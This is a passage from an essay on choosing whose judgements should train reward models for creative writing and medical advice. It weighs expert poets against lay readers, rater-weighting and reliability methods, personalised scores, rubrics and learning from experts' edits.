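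Mill's test gives the poets less authority than a developer might hope. Mill was comparing kinds of pleasure, such as those of the intellect and the senses, and two goldfish poems don't offer different kinds of pleasure. His test also requires "all or almost all" of the judges to agree. The poets come close to that on poems A and B, but those who scored the SciFaiku poems often disagreed with each other. And a poet who has lost a newcomer's enjoyment of simple rhymes can no longer compare both pleasures.

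Informed-preference accounts of welfare instead make the reader the judge, because they define what is good for you as what you would want if you knew enough about the alternatives. In "Facts and Values" (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you are now. That version of you might love Eliot and still recommend the couplets if you have five minutes to read before a child's bedtime.

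The poets' labels are then only indirect evidence, useful to the extent that more reading would lead this reader to judge as they do. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that becoming fully informed might change a person so much that the new person's wishes would have no authority over the old one's life. A developer can partly avoid this problem by collecting labels from lay readers who have reread both poems over several weeks. They would be better informed than on a first reading but still recognisably the same people.

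An experts-only reward model is also open to the charge of elitism, since it could spread the taste of one social group, as Bourdieu's account implies. Pooling labels doesn't avoid this problem, because the pool itself may be selected for its views. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for agreeing with its researchers. But a developer who selects raters for their taste makes a more deliberate choice, and hides it by calling the result "quality". The objection is much weaker if users know that published poets chose the style and can ask for a different one.

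### Giving some raters more weight

Weighting looks like a compromise, since everyone's labels count but the experts' count for more. Let $w$ be the experts' share of the total weight. Poem B comes out ahead if the weighted share for A falls below one half:

$$0.15w + 0.70(1-w) < 0.5 \quad\text{which gives}\quad w > \frac{0.20}{0.55} \approx 0.364$$

The experts therefore need more than about 36% of the weight. They make up 10% of the raters, so each of their labels has to count slightly more than five times as much as a lay label. If they get half the weight, B leads by 0.30, which implies that 57.5% of people would choose it. At the threshold, the model would score the two poems equally, although both groups have a clear preference.

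The developer could pick the weight by hand, but most research tries to estimate it from each rater's competence. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) was an early statement of the problem for RLHF. It multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by $\beta$, a number for the rater's expertise on that pair.

A high $\beta$ means the rater nearly always picks the output with the higher true score, and a $\beta$ of 0 means the rater picks at random. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers with different specialities, who compared attempts to balance a pole on a cart or to make a figure walk. Sending each question to the teacher with the most expertise raised the average reward from 259 to 890 in the walking task and from 396 to 756 in the balancing task, though the five balancing runs varied a great deal. The researchers gave the software each teacher's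 expertise and left estimating it to others.

In this model, a person without expertise makes random errors about one true score and never has a different preference. The model can't describe lay readers who choose A 70% of the time when the "true" score favours B, because with any $\beta$ of 0 or more, the predicted rate of choosing A is at most 50%. If poems have no single true score, the model misdescribes the poets as well.

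Newer methods estimate raters' competence but still assume that each question has one correct answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) acknowledges that people often disagree about subjective topics, but treats their disagreement as unreliability around a hidden correct answer. *REALM* (2026) learns one number for each rater's expertise, without knowing the right answers. On tasks with more than two options, its estimates for the most reliable raters were 0.81 to 0.99, close to the true value of 0.9. On a two-option task, its estimate for the reliable rater was only 0.28. Developers would most need the method to work on two-option tasks, because most preference labels have two options.

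### Flipping a rater's labels

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows the multiplier to be negative. The method fits a shared score and, at the same time, a separate trust value for each rater. Votes from a rater with positive trust count as usual, those from a rater with trust near zero hardly count, and those from a rater with negative trust count in reverse, so that a vote for B becomes evidence for A. This lets a developer learn from a saboteur who always gives the wrong answer.

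It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which raters are reliable and which are opposed, because the model predicts the same choices if every score and every trust value changes sign. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal scores for every output and equal trust in every rater, so that the larger group determines the signs. With three reliable simulated raters and one opposed one, the method chose the correct signs in all 200 runs. With one reliable rater and three opposed ones, it failed in all 200.

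In the 90/10 example, the method would rank A above B and, like Dawid and Skene's reliability model, count the poets' votes in reverse. If it fitted both groups perfectly, A would lead by 1.73, compared with 0.85 from the lay labels alone, so the poets' opposition would raise the model's confidence that A is better. If poets made up more than 36% of the raters, the first step would favour B, and the method would reverse the lay readers' votes instead.

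A developer who trusts poets might want that result, and could get it by using an anchor set to fix the direction. But flipping lay taste treats a lay reader's enjoyment of a poem as evidence that the poem is bad. It also assumes that lay readers and experts disagree about everything, but they partly agreed in most of the experiments, especially about the ten-minute stories. If students mark down a story because its ending is missing, flipping their labels would reward the missing ending.

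Hosseini and colleagues designed the method for a problem in which simulated robots have a known goal and some raters report the opposite of the truth. It suits that problem, but a reader who likes couplets isn't reversing a true answer.

### A separate score for each audience

The developer could instead train one reward model that takes the audience as an input. It would favour A for lay readers and B for poets, so neither group's labels would distort the other's score. In the example, giving each group its favourite poem would match the choice of 71.5% of readers, compared with 64.5% if everyone got A. The overall gain is modest because there are few poets, but the share of poets who get the poem they prefer rises from 15% to 85%.

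Marco and colleagues argue for evaluation that takes account of the reader in this way. They also describe a proposal by Bizzoni and colleagues to average literary judgements only within professional or social groups, whose members tend to judge consistently. But judgements within a group can still vary a lot. The students hardly agreed with each other about the SciFaiku poems, so an average "lay" score would describe few of them well.

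A more radical objection to any single scale of quality is that people have different tastes, and an average of them may suit nobody. Replacing crowd workers with distinguished editors doesn't help, because it only replaces one average with another. The problem grows as a developer optimises harder for the average, because the outputs that score highest on a shared scale are seldom any given person's favourites.

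The SciFaiku figures allow a rough estimate of the problem's size. Two students' scores correlated at about 0.12, so one student's scores would correlate with the students' shared taste at the square root of that, or 0.35. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 poems and keeps the one that best fits the shared taste. If scores follow a bell curve, that poem would be about 3.85 standard deviations above average on the shared scale, but only about 1.3 above average on a typical student's own scale. That student could find a poem they like about as much by reading seven and keeping their favourite.

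If the developer selected by the poets' shared taste instead, the student would rate the winning poem only about 0.3 standard deviations above average, which is less than the gain from picking the better of two random poems. These estimates probably exaggerate the differences in taste, because some of the students' disagreement came from carelessness. They are also based on scores for creativity, not enjoyment. But they are still a strong reason not to use either panel's scale for a reader whose taste is unknown.

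The natural conclusion is that a reward model should score each text separately for each person. In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 people each picked the short creative text they preferred in each of 100 pairs. The study's models predicted personal choices with 75.8% accuracy and collective ones with 67.7%. This is encouraging for personal scores, but most users would not make 100 comparisons before using a model.

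Asking users what they like, or offering a menu with settings such as "accessible" and "literary", would be quicker, but Chung and colleagues found that people's stated tastes were of limited use in predicting their choices. Many users would also never open the menu, so the developer would still have to choose whose taste is the default.

Letting users choose is justified even without accurate predictions. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended people's freedom to follow their own tastes even when others think them foolish, and a reader who picks the "wrong" setting harms no one. Choice also answers much of the objection that relying on experts is elitist, because a reader who asks for a poem that poets would admire has asked for the poets' judgement.

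A model that learns personal scores only from past choices will keep giving couplets to a reader who has never tried anything else. Mill required competent judges to know both of the pleasures they compare, and this reader can't learn the second from a system that never offers it. A developer could reduce this problem by occasionally showing an unfamiliar style and letting the reader decline it.

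### Criteria instead of choices

A bare choice contains very little information, so developers have looked for richer kinds of label. One is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or a language model applies to each text. Its great advantage is that people can read the criteria and object to them, which they can't do with unexplained choices. The rubric in *Beyond Correctness*, for example, reserves the top score for texts with real creativity and flair, and scores well-structured but predictable texts lower. A reader who values clarity over surprise can dispute that criterion.

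In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's preferences a rubric can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts that had received real verdicts, such as votes, prizes and publication. For each kind of verdict, they trained one model on the texts themselves and another only on the texts' scores on a long list of criteria, which language models had proposed and refined. They then compared how much better than chance each model performed.

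A model predicting votes on r/WritingPrompts stories ranked a more successful story above a less successful one with probability 0.792 using the full text and 0.665 using the criteria. Guessing would give 0.5, so the criteria captured about 57% of the full-text model's improvement over guessing (0.165 of 0.292). Adding criteria after the first 144 barely helped. The criteria seem to miss qualities such as novelty and surprise, which readers can recognise but struggle to define.

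The 57% may be too low. The full model learned some features that had nothing to do with quality, and its result fell towards 0.73 as the researchers corrected for more of them. If the result for the criteria didn't fall too, their share would be a little over 70%.

For best-of lists chosen by editors and judges, the criteria captured everything that the full model could predict. Curators' choices were generally easier to put into words than the votes of a crowd. Switching from votes to a rubric may therefore move the labels towards editors' taste as well as explain them. However, both models often predicted expert selections poorly. Where the full model has learned little, a rubric can match it without capturing much of what guided the experts' choices.

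Spangher and colleagues also had both models rank AI-written stories for the same prompts. In one example about a necromancer, the criteria-based model favoured a scene between master and apprentice that was half dialogue and had plenty of escalation and payoff. The full model favoured a first-person account with no dialogue and a stronger voice. Nobody asked readers which they preferred, so this shows only that the two methods would train a language model to write different kinds of story.

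Even a good rubric needs someone to apply it. The paper cites a study of food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Reviewing each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding more rules didn't.

### Learning from experts' edits

An expert can also show what is wrong with a text by repairing it. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that trained writers had edited, making about eight changes to each. It treated every edited version as better than the original, and also included quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. An edit marks where the problem is, and the expert doesn't have to choose between two bad paragraphs. A thousand of these examples were enough to train a useful reward model, so expert judgement need not be as expensive as the hourly rates suggest.

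Nine professional writers, recruited through leading American writing programmes, ranked first drafts against edited versions. They agreed with the reward model's order 66% of the time. Agreement rose with the gap between the model's two scores, from 55% when they were within half a point to 80% when they were more than three points apart.

Fein and colleagues tested their reward model, trained on Reddit votes, on the five collections of pairs that Chakrabarty and colleagues had used. Each figure is the share of pairs where the model agreed with the label.

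| Test set | Who judged | Trained on expert edits | Trained on Reddit votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Experts | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Art or Artifice | Experts | 80.6% | 47.2% |
| LAMP (edited drafts) | Experts | 72.6% | 47.8% |
| Style Mimic | Experts | 67.3% | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | Crowd | 51.0% | 53.8% |

Training on edits may mainly have taught the first model to recognise the habits of AI prose, which is only part of expert literary judgement. The first three sets include many AI-written texts, and a program that only detects AI writing also scores 100% on Synthetic Mirror. In Style Mimic, where people wrote both passages, the model trained on edits and the one trained on votes do equally well. Recognising AI prose is still useful for cleaning up a chatbot's drafts.

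In the last row, neither model predicts the choices of LM Arena's users much better than a coin toss, even though one of them was trained on a crowd's preferences. Crowds and the texts they judge vary, so a model trained on one crowd may not predict what a wider public prefers.

Chakrabarty and colleagues later added published work to the training data and set its scores by hand. They gave 10 to paragraphs by award-winning authors and 7.5 to paragraphs that writing students had published in prestigious magazines. The new model rated award-winning authors' writing above language models' writing, including in passages it hadn't seen. The high scores may be deserved, but the researchers used the authors' reputation as a measure of quality when they trained the model.

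### Answers that can be wrong

The case for using expert labels is stronger when an answer can be wrong. Someone who prefers GPT-3's advice about air under the skin wants to get better, not to have pointless surgery, and chose the answer because they believed it would help. If a doctor shows them the evidence, they will probably change their mind, so following the doctor's label respects what they want. A reader who prefers the goldfish poem in couplets has no comparable reason to change their mind when they learn that poets prefer the other one.

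An informed-preference account gives a clearer result for medicine than for poetry, and the charge of elitism is weaker. A doctor's training is relevant because it helps the doctor predict what will happen to the patient, whatever the doctor's social class. Pooling expert and lay labels is harder to defend, since the public in Shekar and colleagues' experiment rated low-accuracy answers about as highly as doctors' answers. Estimating each rater's reliability also makes more sense where a correct answer exists, though even clinicians often disagree.

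Doctors still shouldn't decide everything, since the oncologists and patients in Bai and colleagues' study disagreed about which replies were empathetic. A developer could have clinicians score accuracy and patients score clarity and empathy. Adding the scores would be dangerous, because a high score for clarity could offset a harmful mistake. It is safer to discard the answers that clinicians consider inaccurate and use the patients' ratings to choose among the rest.

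The same division works for a legal answer or a translated novel. A bilingual translator can reject a version that wrongly calls a lord a bard, and readers can then choose which of the faithful versions they would rather keep reading. Translators may prefer a different style from those readers, but knowing the original gives them no special authority on style.
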